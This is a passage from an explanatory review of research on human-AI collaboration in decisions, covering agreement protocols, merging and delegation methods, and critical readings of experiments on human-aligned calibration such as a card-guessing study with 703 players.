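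The 2026 paper also assumes that the model and its alignment with the doctor stay fixed. According to Hartline, always choosing the option with the best record is optimal when cases are independent draws from one distribution, but it can fail completely otherwise. Hartline gives a sequence in which this rule earns nothing, while sticking to either of two options would earn about half the maximum. Few hospitals will face such an extreme sequence, but a software update can change what b means, and a doctor who gains experience may come to mean something different by "high" confidence. In either case, some of the old records would point to the wrong cut-off.

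## Conversation, combination and delegation between a person and a model

So far, the model has shown the doctor one number, and the doctor has made the decision. Software can also exchange several predictions with the doctor, combine the doctor's opinion with the model's prediction, or choose which of the two handles a case. The problem from the 30-patient clinic, a prediction that is accurate only on average, also occurs in all of these arrangements.

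### Exchanging predictions until they agree

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, consider a doctor and a model that have different information about the same patients. For each patient, they take turns:

1. The model predicts the chance of a positive outcome.
2. The doctor replies with a prediction, taking the model's into account.
3. If the last two predictions differ by less than a tolerance ε, the conversation ends. Otherwise the model makes a new prediction, the doctor replies again, and so on.
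4. After the conversation, both receive the outcome.

The doctor never has to describe the evidence, such as how the patient reacted to touch. The doctor replies after seeing the model's prediction, so the reply is not the human confidence h of the earlier sections.

The idea goes back to Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two perfect Bayesians with the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. Collina and colleagues replace perfect reasoning with a weaker requirement, conversation calibration. Among the cases that reach a given round, where one party last predicted v′ and the other replied v, a fraction v must turn out positive. This must hold for every v and v′. In practice, one sorts the values of v′ into narrow ranges.

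For the model, this is multicalibration with groups defined by the doctor's last prediction. The number of groups stays manageable because the condition doesn't require accuracy given the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any model meet the condition. It uses the original model for the opening prediction, then keeps a separate record of outcomes for each round and each range of the doctor's predictions, and calibrates its replies within each record.

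### Why disagreements run out

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for a group of patients and the doctor replies with 0.5 for all of them. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, half of these patients turn out positive. The mean squared error in the group is then 0.29 for the model's prediction and 0.25 for the doctor's. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between 0.3 and 0.5. This holds in general: if a fraction v of the cases are positive, then

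average of (v′ − Y)² = average of (v − Y)² + (v − v′)².

A disagreement means a gap of at least ε, so each one lowers the squared error by at least ε² for the patients concerned. As long as more than a fraction δ of conversations are still going, the average squared error over all patients falls by at least ε²δ per round. This average starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so after 1/(ε²δ) rounds at most a fraction δ of the conversations are still going. With ε = δ = 0.1, the doctor and the model agree to within 10 percentage points on at least 90% of patients after at most 1,000 rounds.

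For yes-or-no outcomes, this bound is about four times larger than necessary, because a calibrated prediction of such an outcome has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. Even 250 rounds would be impractical in a clinic, but the bound describes a worst case in which every disagreement is barely larger than ε. In the 30-patient clinic, one reply is enough. The model predicts 0.3 or 0.6, depending on its sign. A doctor who knows how the two signs interact replies with 0 or 1, and the mean squared error drops from 0.220 to zero.

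The number of patients required is a more serious obstacle. With a finite number of patients, calibration is only approximate. In that case, Collina and colleagues guarantee agreement within 2/(ε²δ) rounds after on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) patients. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is a billion patients, ignoring constant factors. Their analysis allows an adversary to choose the outcomes, so ordinary practice would presumably require far fewer.

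The two parties can also exchange recommended actions, such as "treat" or "wait", which is easier for a doctor than stating probabilities. They agree when each party's predictions put the other's action within ε of the best one, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Calibration now means that predictions are right on average across the cases with a given pair of successive recommendations. If the doctor rejects the model's action because another seems better by more than ε, the switch raises average utility by more than ε in those cases. Each disagreement therefore gains ε instead of ε², and the bound falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds.

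### The doctor has to be calibrated too

The argument requires an improvement in every round, including the doctor's rounds, so the doctor must also satisfy the condition. Although Collina and colleagues point out that the condition is much weaker than perfect rationality, it is still much stronger than ordinary calibration.

Suppose the doctor in the 30-patient clinic ignores the model and always replies with 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the doctor's own sign. These replies are perfectly calibrated overall. But for the 4 patients with both signs, the model predicts 0.6, the doctor replies with 0.6, and the conversation ends in immediate agreement, even though none of the four has the disease.

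The model can make up for part of this. With ε = 0.1, the conversation continues only for the 12 patients on whom the two predictions differ, and all 12 are ill. The algorithm soon learns to respond to such disagreements with a value near 1. If the doctor accepts that value and treats everyone whose final prediction is above 0.5, the decision is correct for 26 patients.

To get all 30 right, the doctor would need to know how often each pair of opinions goes with the disease. Theorem 3 of the 2023 paper doesn't assume this knowledge, but the agreement theorem assumes that the doctor has learned at least enough of it to be calibrated in each group.

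### Agreement without pooled information

Two parties can also agree while ignoring most of their combined knowledge. The two experts in the earlier coin-toss example would immediately agree on 50% and never find the answer.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, prove that a conversation does pool the information under stricter requirements on both parties. In each group of cases with the same two successive predictions, the party making the second one must do at least as well as any rule from a chosen class that uses only that party's evidence. The chosen classes must also satisfy a "weak learning" condition: whenever some rule using all the evidence beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's evidence must also beat a constant guess, if only slightly. The final predictions then have an average squared error almost as low as that of the best rule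 using all the evidence, although neither party sees the other's evidence.

Linear rules satisfy the weak learning condition because a linear rule that uses all the evidence is the sum of one part that uses the doctor's evidence and one that uses the model's. If neither part is correlated with the outcome, their sum isn't either.

How much this guarantees depends on the problem. In the 30-patient clinic, the best linear rule gives a 22% chance of disease to patients with neither sign, 49% to those with one and 76% to those with both. The doctor who wrongly assumed independent evidence calculated nearly the same probabilities, and both sets lead to the same 14 right decisions. The rule's mean squared error is 0.204, only slightly better than the 0.220 of either party alone. A conversation can do better, as it did when the doctor replied 0 or 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

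The 2025 paper shows that the back-and-forth is necessary even for linear rules, by constructing a case in which no formula applied to the two opening predictions can match the best linear rule. The paper's positive result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues, which covers only fixed formulas for predictions that don't change in response to each other.

Exchanging only recommended actions can hide information that exchanging probabilities would reveal. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three pieces of evidence. It works equally well if a model has the first and third and a doctor has the second. For some patients, the model starts at 70%. The doctor's evidence lowers this to 55% and lets the model use its other piece, which lowers it to 45%. With a threshold of 50%, the right decision is not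 to treat. But if they exchange only recommendations, the model recommends treatment, the doctor agrees, and the model learns nothing from the reply. In a quarter of all cases, the final decision differs from the one that all the evidence supports.

Shi and colleagues also tested conversation calibration, though with language models on both sides. Two agents each saw half of a small maze and exchanged messages about the next move for four rounds. Stating probabilities worked no better than proposing moves for three of the four models tested, and only slightly better for the fourth. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability using the previous message. This at least doubled the average success rate for every model.

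Part of that gain came from the task's layout and had little to do with conversation. The exit was always at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that overrode predictions of "up" and "left" did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

A related approach replaces the single probability with a set of possible outcomes, such as a short list of diagnoses. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person and the model build this list together under two limits. One limits how often the model removes the right answer when the person had included it, and the other limits how often the model fails to add the right answer when the person had missed it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to longer exchanges, where the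 model's earlier lists can influence what the person proposes next, and lets users define what counts as harm or help.

### Merging a label with the model's probabilities

Other systems collect one opinion from the person and one from the model, then merge them by formula. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines two such methods. In both, the model supplies probabilities and the person supplies only a label, such as "ill". One method trains a second model that takes the label and the probabilities as inputs. The other, which Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers proposed in 2021, updates the model's probability by Bayes' rule, using how often the person says "ill" when a patient is ill and when a patient is healthy.

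The analysis assumes that the model and the person both start out calibrated, meaning that the probabilities each assigns match the true rates in the groups of cases each distinguishes. The person's probabilities are private, and the person chooses a label at random according to them. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 60% chance of being ill therefore says "ill" 60% of the time.

The merged prediction generally stays calibrated only within the model's groups. Suppose the model puts 200 patients in one group by giving them all the same probability. The doctor privately puts 100 of them at 60% and 100 at 90%, and both figures are right. The doctor says "ill" about 60 of the first 100 and 90 of the second. Of these 150 patients, 36 + 81 = 117 have the disease, so the best merged prediction is 78%. This is correct for the 150 together, but too high for the patients the doctor put at 60% and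 too low for those at 90%.

A label leaves out how sure the doctor was, and no formula can restore that afterwards. Removing the random draw wouldn't help, because a doctor who always named the likelier outcome would say "ill" about all 200 patients, and the difference between the groups would disappear. In simulations of the first method, Nalisnick and colleagues found a calibration error of zero within the model's groups, but of 0.09 or 0.14 within the person's. They suggest collecting several labels per case or multicalibrating the model for the person's groups, as in human-aligned calibration.

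Another weakness of the method based on Bayes' rule is that it assumes the label is independent of the model's output among cases with the same outcome. Suppose the doctor and the model judge the same scan, and the model, which already uses all the information in the scan, gives a 70% probability of illness. The doctor, who correctly labels 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, says "ill". The formula multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by four, which gives a probability of about 90%. But the doctor's label added no new evidence, so the probability is still 70%.

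Nalisnick and colleagues tested the effect of this double counting on ImageNet-16H, which contains 28,997 image classifications by 145 people. They varied the calibration of an image-recognition network by making its probabilities more or less extreme, then merged each version's predictions with one human label per image. The best-calibrated version never produced the best merged predictions, whether measured by accuracy, calibration error or log-likelihood (a score that drops most for confident mistakes). The people and the network had seen the same images, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

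For photographs of skin lesions, by contrast, the best-calibrated network also gave the best merged predictions when a simulated "person" knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Calibrating the model before merging is therefore safer when the person's evidence differs from the model's.

### Choosing who handles the case

In delegation, a component called the rejector assigns each case to the model or the person, and only that party's prediction is used. This saves labour. In online content moderation, for example, a model can remove obvious violations and leave ambiguous posts to people. The ideal rejector sends a case to the person when the person's chance of being right is higher than the model's confidence in its most likely label.

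Nobody alters the predictions, so they stay as calibrated as they were. But the rejector now needs an accurate estimate of when the person is right, and the person's average accuracy is not enough. Suppose the model is 75% confident in each of 200 cases, which fall into two groups of 100, and it is right in 75% of each group. The person is right in 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. A rejector that can't distinguish the groups estimates the person's accuracy at 77.5%, which is perfectly calibrated for the 200 cases. Because this is higher than the model's 75%, it sends every case to the person, who gets 155 right. Sending only the first group to the person and leaving the second to the model would have given 95 + 75 = 170 correct answers.

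Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated rejector is optimal only if its groups separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is better. They recommend giving the rejector the model's output as an input, which many existing systems don't do. But the more varied the person's expertise, the finer the groups must be, and a rejector that tracked this expertise closely enough might make the person unnecessary.

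Hidden information makes the requirement impossible to meet. If the two halves differ only in something the person will notice on examining the patient, the rejector must assign the case before anyone has that information. It can use only the average of 77.5%, and no amount of data will recover the 15 lost cases. Yet hidden information is often the best reason to involve a person. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore consider combination more natural in such settings, since it uses the person's judgment of the case itself. Combination requires the person to judge every case, however.

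Delegation also can't help when both parties are wrong. In the 30-patient clinic, the doctor and the model would each wrongly treat the 4 patients with both signs, so no rejector could get more than 26 patients right.

### Finding the cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

Multicalibration can also show where a person's judgment would improve predictions. Human-aligned calibration groups cases by the person's confidence to correct the model, whereas *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* groups cases that a given class of algorithms cannot tell apart and tests whether the person can. Within each group, no algorithm in the class makes predictions that vary appreciably with the outcome. If the person's predictions do, a simple regression on them has a lower squared error in that group than any of the algorithms. The reduction is at least four times the squared covariance between the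 person's predictions and the outcomes, apart from a small error term.

The paper applies this to 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. It took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But for 148 of the patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms gave a positive result, so their answers could not separate the ill from the healthy. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in this group, while identifying 84.0% of the ill.

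The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients were ill and 42 were healthy. The radiologist cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 ill ones. That made the radiologist right about 107 patients, compared with 106 for the algorithms, so deferring to the radiologist would have gained only one more correct diagnosis. The radiologist's opinion was still informative, since 79% of the patients called positive were ill, compared with 49% of the others. A doctor who treats patients with at least a 60% chance of illness could use the opinion to decide whom to treat, but one with a threshold of 10% would treat everybody anyway.

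These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no hidden information, but emergency physicians often have some. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. At most values of a standard risk score, the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge predicted which of the patients with that score would suffer an adverse event.

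This approach avoids part of the rejector's problem. A hospital can identify the 148 X-rays from the algorithms' output alone and request a second opinion on those, without having to predict which opinion will be right.

### The records each method needs

The methods differ in how much they require people, models and outcomes to appear together in the same records.

| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
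| Recalibration for each level of h | Human confidence, model confidence and outcome for the same cases |
| Conversation | Successive predictions from real exchanges, with the outcome of each case |
| Merging with a second model | Human label, model probabilities and outcome for the same cases |
| Merging by Bayes' rule | Features and outcomes for the model, labels and outcomes for the person; the cases can be different |
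| Delegation | Features, human prediction and outcome for the same cases, with enough cases in every fine group |
| Testing human judgment within groups | Features and outcomes to form the groups, then human predictions and outcomes within each |

Conversation records are the hardest to reuse because the doctor was replying to a particular model. A hospital that replaces the model can't assume that the old conversations still apply. Records of opinions that doctors formed alone don't have this problem.

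Merging by Bayes' rule requires the least data collection, because a hospital can estimate the doctor's track record from old cases that the model never processed. But the hospital can't tell from these separate records whether the doctor and the model make the same mistakes. To check the independence assumption, it would need some cases with both opinions and the outcome, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

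## Experiments with people

The theorems describe the best that a monotone decision-maker could do with a given model. How well people actually do has to be measured, and most of the evidence on alignment comes from two datasets. For their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed judgments that other researchers had collected. For their 2025 paper, they designed a card game that let them control how well the model was aligned with the players.

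### Four existing tasks

The 2023 analysis uses the Human-AI Interactions dataset of Vodrahalli and colleagues, which contains 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people. In each of the four tasks (Art, Cities, Sarcasm and Census), participants chose between two answers and stated their confidence, h. They then saw the model's confidence, b, and could revise their own. The dataset records all three confidence values and the outcome.

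Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited people in several countries and told them different things about how accurate the advice was. To keep these differences out of the results, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used only participants from the United States who had heard that the advice was 80% accurate. This left 15,063 predictions by 471 people.

The experiments used a crowd instead of a model, and its confidence b was a noisy average of the confidence that about 50 other people had stated for the same question. The theory still applies because it makes no assumption about the source of b. But the crowd had seen the same material as the participants, so its advantage came from averaging many opinions rather than from extra information, such as the scan that the clinic's model can read and the doctor cannot.

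To estimate the true chance of a positive outcome for each combination of h and b, the researchers divided b into eight bins of equal width and h into three levels with about the same number of predictions in each. In Art, for example, "low" meant a confidence of up to 0.25 and "high" meant more than 0.74. In Art and Cities, neither answer is naturally the positive one, so they picked the positive answer at random for each question.

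They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. It doesn't require a decision threshold. The last three columns of the table give the AUC for the model's confidence and for the person's first and revised confidence.

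| Task | EAE | MAE | Average calibration error | Largest calibration error | Model alone | Person alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.000062 | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.158 | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| Art | 0.00045 | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.186 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.0038 | 0.224 | 0.085 | 0.310 | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Census | 0.0090 | 0.298 | 0.109 | 0.270 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

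In Cities, only one pair of cells was in the wrong order. The expected alignment error (EAE) averages that pair's drop of 0.013 over about 200 pairs.

In all four tasks, people ranked the cases better with the model than without it. They did better than the model alone only in Cities, the best-aligned task. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take this as support for their theory, since misalignment should limit people's performance in the other three.

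### How much the four tasks can show

The pattern is weaker than it first appears. In Cities, people using the model did 0.3 percentage points better than the model alone, and the paper gives no margin of error. In Census, the worst-aligned task, they did only 0.1 points worse. The large shortfalls were in Art (4.7 points) and Sarcasm (3.4 points), where alignment was better than in Census but worse than in Cities.

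The model's lead over unaided people fits these shortfalls better than alignment does. The model led by 14.0 points in Art and 7.4 in Sarcasm, but only 5.4 in Cities and 2.7 in Census. People who move only part of the way toward a much better model will end up well behind it, whether or not it is aligned with them.

The comparison in Theorem 3 is also with the best policy that uses both h and b, rather than with the model alone. Despite the misalignment, participants in Art could have adopted the model's confidence, and they would then have scored 86.7% instead of 82.0%.

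The estimates of alignment are uncertain too. Each task had only about 32 different questions, or about four per bin of b if spread evenly. If one of four questions had a different answer, the share of positive outcomes in that bin would change by around 25 percentage points. Collecting thousands of judgments doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all concern the same few questions.

The measured alignment error also depends on the choice of bins. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues used four levels of h and ten bins for b, the maximum alignment error (MAE) rose from 0.298 to 0.673 in Census but fell from 0.224 to 0.130 in Sarcasm. The ranking of the four tasks by MAE stayed the same.

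Even with exact measurements, comparing four tasks couldn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the tasks also differ in subject, difficulty and how good the model is. The tasks rank in the same order by average calibration error as by alignment error, so better calibration could equally explain any advantage in Cities. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that they didn't show a benefit of alignment within any one task, advise caution and call for an experiment to test for one.

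### The card game

They ran that experiment themselves, with 703 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, and published it in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. In each round, the computer picks a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the player has to guess its colour. The round goes as follows:

1. The player sees 21 cards from the pile.
2. The player states a confidence from 0 to 100 that the picked card is red, and makes a first guess.
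3. The player sees the model's confidence that the card is red.
4. The player can revise both the confidence and the guess.
5. The computer reveals the card. A correct final guess wins a point and a wrong one loses a point.

Each player played 24 rounds and at the end received a bonus of £0.12 per point, so the largest possible bonus was £2.88.

The model's confidence took 12 values, from 1/13 to 12/13. Each value appeared with two piles, one with more red cards than the model's confidence implied and the other with fewer by the same amount. The errors cancelled out, so the model was perfectly calibrated. For example, a confidence of 8/13, shown as 62%, corresponds to 40 red cards out of 65. The two piles might contain 48 and 32. (The difference of eight cards is invented for this example.)

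Calculating from the 12 values, a player who always chose the colour the model favoured would be right 73% of the time. The players' first guesses were right 66% to 68% of the time, depending on the group, so the model was more accurate than they were, as is the case for many people who use such systems.

The instructions stated that the AI saw the whole pile but that unknown errors might make its confidence inaccurate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that its confidence was in fact about as informative as seeing 13 cards, fewer than the player saw.

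### Changing alignment through the cards

Three groups, each with about 100 players, had the same model and the same kinds of piles, but the computer selected the 21 cards differently for each group. It could make each red card four times as likely to appear as each black card, or the other way round.

- With fair cards, every card in the pile was equally likely to appear.
- With exaggerated cards, the computer favoured red if the pile was redder than the model's confidence implied, and black if it was less red.
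- With reversed cards, the computer favoured black if the pile was redder than the model's confidence implied, and red if it was less red.

For the two piles in the example, players would on average see roughly these shares of red cards:

| Pile | Model's confidence | Fair cards | Exaggerated cards | Reversed cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 red of 65 (74%) | 62% | 74% | 90% | 50% |
| 32 red of 65 (49%) | 62% | 49% | 23% | 75% |

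With fair or exaggerated cards, players are more confident in red when the pile has more red cards, but with reversed cards they are more confident when it has fewer. The model's confidence is the same for both piles, so the reversed order violates the alignment condition.

A fourth group also played with reversed cards, but its model had been recalibrated for each level of the players' confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured alignment in all four groups, dividing the players' confidence into four levels.

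| Group | Players analysed | EAE | MAE | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair cards | 79 | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated cards | 85 | 0.00065 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Reversed cards | 85 | 0.00693 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Reversed cards, recalibrated model | 91 | 0.00236 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The method worked as intended. Reversed cards more than tripled the MAE compared with fair cards, and the EAE was over 20 times as high. Recalibration then lowered the MAE by 40% and the EAE by about two-thirds. (The paper's text describes the second reduction as "a third", but its table shows that the error fell to about a third.)

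In the card game, the better-aligned groups had slightly worse measured calibration, so calibration can't explain any advantage they had. This makes the game better for separating the effects of alignment and calibration than the four tasks, where the two varied together.

### Results by first guess

The researchers called a guess optimal if it named the colour that made up most of the pile. Because the cards misled players more often in some groups than in others, they measured how often the final guess was optimal rather than simply comparing points. They did this separately for rounds in which the first guess was optimal and rounds in which it was not.

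| Comparison | Change when the first guess was not optimal | Change when the first guess was optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Fair or exaggerated cards, compared with reversed cards | At least +15 percentage points (evidence ratio over 100) | −1 or −2 percentage points (evidence ratio below 1) |
| Recalibrated model, compared with the original, both with reversed cards | +2 percentage points (evidence ratio 2.59) | +2 percentage points (evidence ratio over 100) |

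The evidence ratio is the probability that the rate really is higher divided by the probability that it isn't, given the data and the statistical model. A ratio of 2.59 corresponds to a 72% probability of an improvement, and a ratio of 100 to about 99%.

Players in the two better-aligned groups were therefore much more likely to correct a bad first guess and very slightly more likely to abandon a good one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez conclude that the model's advice tends to be more useful when alignment is better.

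### Why the large difference is hard to interpret

Changing the cards changed the players' alignment with the model, but it also changed which mistakes they made and whether the model could correct them.

In the pile with 32 red cards, black is the better guess by one card. With reversed cards, players see about 75% red and guess red. The model's 62% also favours red, so nothing prompts them to reconsider.

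Exaggerated cards mislead players about other piles. Suppose the model's confidence in red is 69% and the pile has 37 red cards, or 57%. The computer shows disproportionately many black cards because the pile is less red than the model's confidence implies. Players see only about 30% red and guess black, while the model's confidence correctly points to red. The same happens whenever exaggeration makes the wrong colour look like the majority, because exaggeration moves the share of red cards shown away from the model's confidence, which must then be on the correct side of 50%.

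When a player with exaggerated cards makes this kind of mistake, the model always points to the right answer, but with reversed cards it often points to the same wrong answer. The researchers' breakdown is consistent with this, since the model and the first guess disagreed less often with reversed cards. Players would have corrected more mistakes with exaggerated cards even if they had given the model the same weight in every group.

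The example also suggests why good first guesses got slightly worse in the better-aligned groups. With fair or exaggerated cards, players tend to guess black for the pile with 32 red cards, which is right, but the model's 62% then shifts their guesses toward red.

Alignment may help people because a model that disagrees with them when they are wrong is more useful than one that agrees. This differs from the mechanism in Theorem 3, which concerns a limit on what monotone policies can achieve. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated that this limit hardly varied between the groups, although the accuracy of the players' final guesses varied more. Most of the gap in accuracy must therefore come from how people used the model rather than from differences in the limit.

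The cards also revealed more about the pile in some groups than in others. The best possible guess from the cards alone would have been right 68.5% of the time in one group and 73.9% in another. Separating the results by first guess removes some but not all of this difference. Two players who both start with a wrong guess may still differ in how confident they are and in the advice they receive.

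### Changing the model instead

A developer usually can't change what a doctor sees, but can change the model. Only the recalibrated group tests the effect of changing the model. Its players saw the same piles and the same shares of red cards as the group with reversed cards and the original model, so the displayed confidence was the only planned difference between the two groups.

To build the correction, the researchers recruited 302 additional players and kept the data from the 260 who passed the attention checks. They applied uniform-mass binning with five bins at each of the four levels of human confidence, which gave a table of 20 numbers. They used the true share of red cards in each pile instead of the colour of the picked card, which makes the estimates much less noisy. A hospital could not do this, because it learns only whether each patient had the disease, not how likely the disease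 was.

The gain was about two percentage points, whether or not the first guess was optimal, or about half a guess per player over 24 rounds. Replacing a wrong guess with the optimal one raises the expected score by at most two points, so the gain was worth less than one point, or 12 pence.

Minor design flaws matter more when the effect is this small. The researchers excluded players whose confidence was unusual in more than one of three attention checks. This removed 17 of the 102 players with the original model and 9 of the 100 with the recalibrated one. Nothing suggests that these exclusions caused the effect, but they left the two groups slightly less comparable than they were after random assignment.

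Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that the gain was small because recalibration removed only part of the misalignment. They expect a larger effect with finer bins or more calibration data.

The researchers' own results give some reason to doubt their explanation. The recalibrated model had an MAE of 0.12, close to the 0.10 in the group with exaggerated cards. If the MAE determined how much people benefit, both groups should have improved by similar amounts over the group with reversed cards. In rounds with a bad first guess, one improved by at least 15 percentage points and the other by 2. The EAE is more consistent with the researchers' explanation, because it was still more than three times as high with the recalibrated model as with exaggerated cards.

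Another possibility is that players didn't rely enough on the corrected number. Players do best by following a recalibrated b, but these players got the same instructions as every other group, and nobody told them that the number already took their own confidence into account.

In the example, a player with reversed cards who sees 75% red might receive a corrected value of about 49%. If the player follows it, they choose black, the better guess. But if they average it with their own 75%, they get 62% and stay with red, so the correction has no effect. An experiment could test this explanation by telling half of the players with a recalibrated model to follow its number. More calibration data would not help players who kept averaging.

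### Do people act monotonically?

Both datasets also provide evidence on the assumption that people follow monotone policies. In the four tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people tended to raise their confidence more when b was higher, at every level of h. People seemed to treat b as the chance of a positive outcome whatever their own initial opinion, even in tasks where some cells were in the wrong order.

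The card game provides more direct evidence because it recorded decisions as well as confidence. Final guesses were monotone on average in all four groups, even with reversed cards, where higher confidence in red could go with a smaller share of red cards. Players saw the picked card after every round, so in principle they could have discovered this, but 24 rounds gave them little chance. The result therefore gives more support to the claim that people's decisions are monotone at first than to the claim that they stay monotone after long experience.

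These are averages over many people, so they would still rise if nine players in ten followed a monotone rule and the tenth did the opposite. The researchers couldn't check individual players, because 24 rounds are too few to cover the 48 combinations of four human levels and 12 model values. They also couldn't test whether a player would repeat a decision in the same situation, because no player saw the same type of pile twice.

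The design of the game may also have made players look more consistent. Just before each guess, the screen showed players a reminder such as "Based on your stated confidence of 23%", which a doctor who never has to put a number on an opinion would not get.

### Later tests

No replication of the card game appears to have been published. The learning simulations of Corvelo Benz and colleagues reused data from the game and the four tasks, with no new participants. The evidence that recalibrating a model for people's confidence improves their decisions therefore comes from one comparison between groups of 91 and 85 players.

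*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026) reports an experiment on a different effect of the displayed confidence. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first made 100 judgments with feedback on the correct answers. They then practised with the predictions of an image-recognition network that was right about 94% of the time, and finally made judgments without help.

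All participants used the same network, but three groups saw its output in different forms. The first saw the original probabilities, which understated the network's high accuracy. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted category.

Only the participants who had seen the original, poorly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from about 25 to 20 percentage points. They had learned to give fewer extreme answers. Their accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but the other groups' accuracy rose nearly as much.

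The paper calls the conflict between what is accurate for the model and what is useful for the learner an "alignment problem", which differs from human-alignment as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define it. If the recalibration kept the network's values in the same order and didn't merge any of them, the original and recalibrated probabilities were equally aligned with any set of human judgments, so human-alignment can't explain why only one of them helped. The experiment also measured what people did after the model was gone, not how well they decided with it.

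At the start, nearly half of the participants' answers were at or below 10% or at or above 90%. After practice with the cautious probabilities, fewer than 40% of answers were that extreme. This shift raises a practical problem for recalibration. If working with a model changes what people mean by "90% sure", a correction table built from their earlier confidence values will gradually become less accurate.

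## Where the guarantee fails in use

Human-aligned calibration can fail in everyday use for several reasons, including an outdated correction table. The theory assumes that a doctor reports their confidence h reliably, always means the same thing by it, and makes yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no outcomes.

### Counting the same opinion twice

A recalibrated b already includes the doctor's opinion, so averaging the two counts that opinion twice. Suppose the doctor's confidence is 0.3, the model displays 0.6 and the treatment threshold is 0.5. Of the patients with this pair of values, 60% have the disease, so the doctor should treat. A doctor who averages the two numbers gets 0.45, doesn't treat, and is right about 40 of every 100 such patients instead of 60.

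The mistake does more harm when the doctor has a strong opinion. Averaging reverses the right decision whenever h and the displayed value are on opposite sides of the threshold and the displayed value is closer to it. This happens for displayed values between 0.5 and 0.7 when h = 0.3, and between 0.5 and 0.9 when h = 0.1. A doctor with h = 0.1 who sees 0.85 gets an average of 0.475 and doesn't treat, which is right for 15% of such patients, whereas treating would be right for 85%.

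The doctor can't tell from the screen whether a displayed 0.6 comes from an ordinary model or a recalibrated one. A hospital that switches from one to the other therefore has to tell its doctors, perhaps by labelling the number "including your own assessment". No published experiment appears to have tried this.

### Careless and coarse reports

Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume that h takes a few distinct levels, but people don't always report the same level for the same evidence. Suppose the doctor in the 30-patient clinic enters the wrong level for one patient in five, at random. If the developer recalibrates the model on these records, the model displays the following values.

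| Reported human confidence | Original b = 0.3 | Original b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

These values are accurate for the confidence the doctor reports, so the guarantee still holds. But it now compares the doctor with the best policy for noisy reports, which is right for only 24 of the 30 patients on average.

Things are worse if the doctor becomes careless only after the developer has collected the records. The model still displays 0 or 1, as in the original clinic, but 14% of the patients for whom it displays 0 are ill. A doctor with a 10% treatment threshold would leave all the patients in this group untreated.

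Coarse confidence levels are another problem. If "high" covers everything from 0.75 to 1, a doctor who is 76% sure and one who is 99% sure see the same corrected number. The second doctor may have good reason to estimate a higher probability, but the correct adjustment would depend on how the doctor's confidence compares with the typical confidence at that level, which doctors are unlikely to know.

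Finer levels of the decision-maker's confidence h would help, but they would leave fewer records in each cell. With 1,000 records, three levels of h and ten bins for the model's confidence b, a cell holds 33 records on average, and a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With six levels of h, the margin is about 24 points.

The cells with the fewest patients are often those where the doctor and the model strongly disagree, because the two usually judge much of the same evidence. The definition of α-alignment lets a developer exclude these cells if they are rare enough. The model still displays a confidence value for those patients, but the theory doesn't cover its accuracy, even though the doctor most needs to know whom to believe in these cases.

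### Confidence that drifts toward the model's

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's confidence moves toward a model's. In the study, 270 people in the United States predicted from eight personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with a model, then another 40 alone. For each question, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%, before seeing the model's answer. The model was right on 80% of its questions, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

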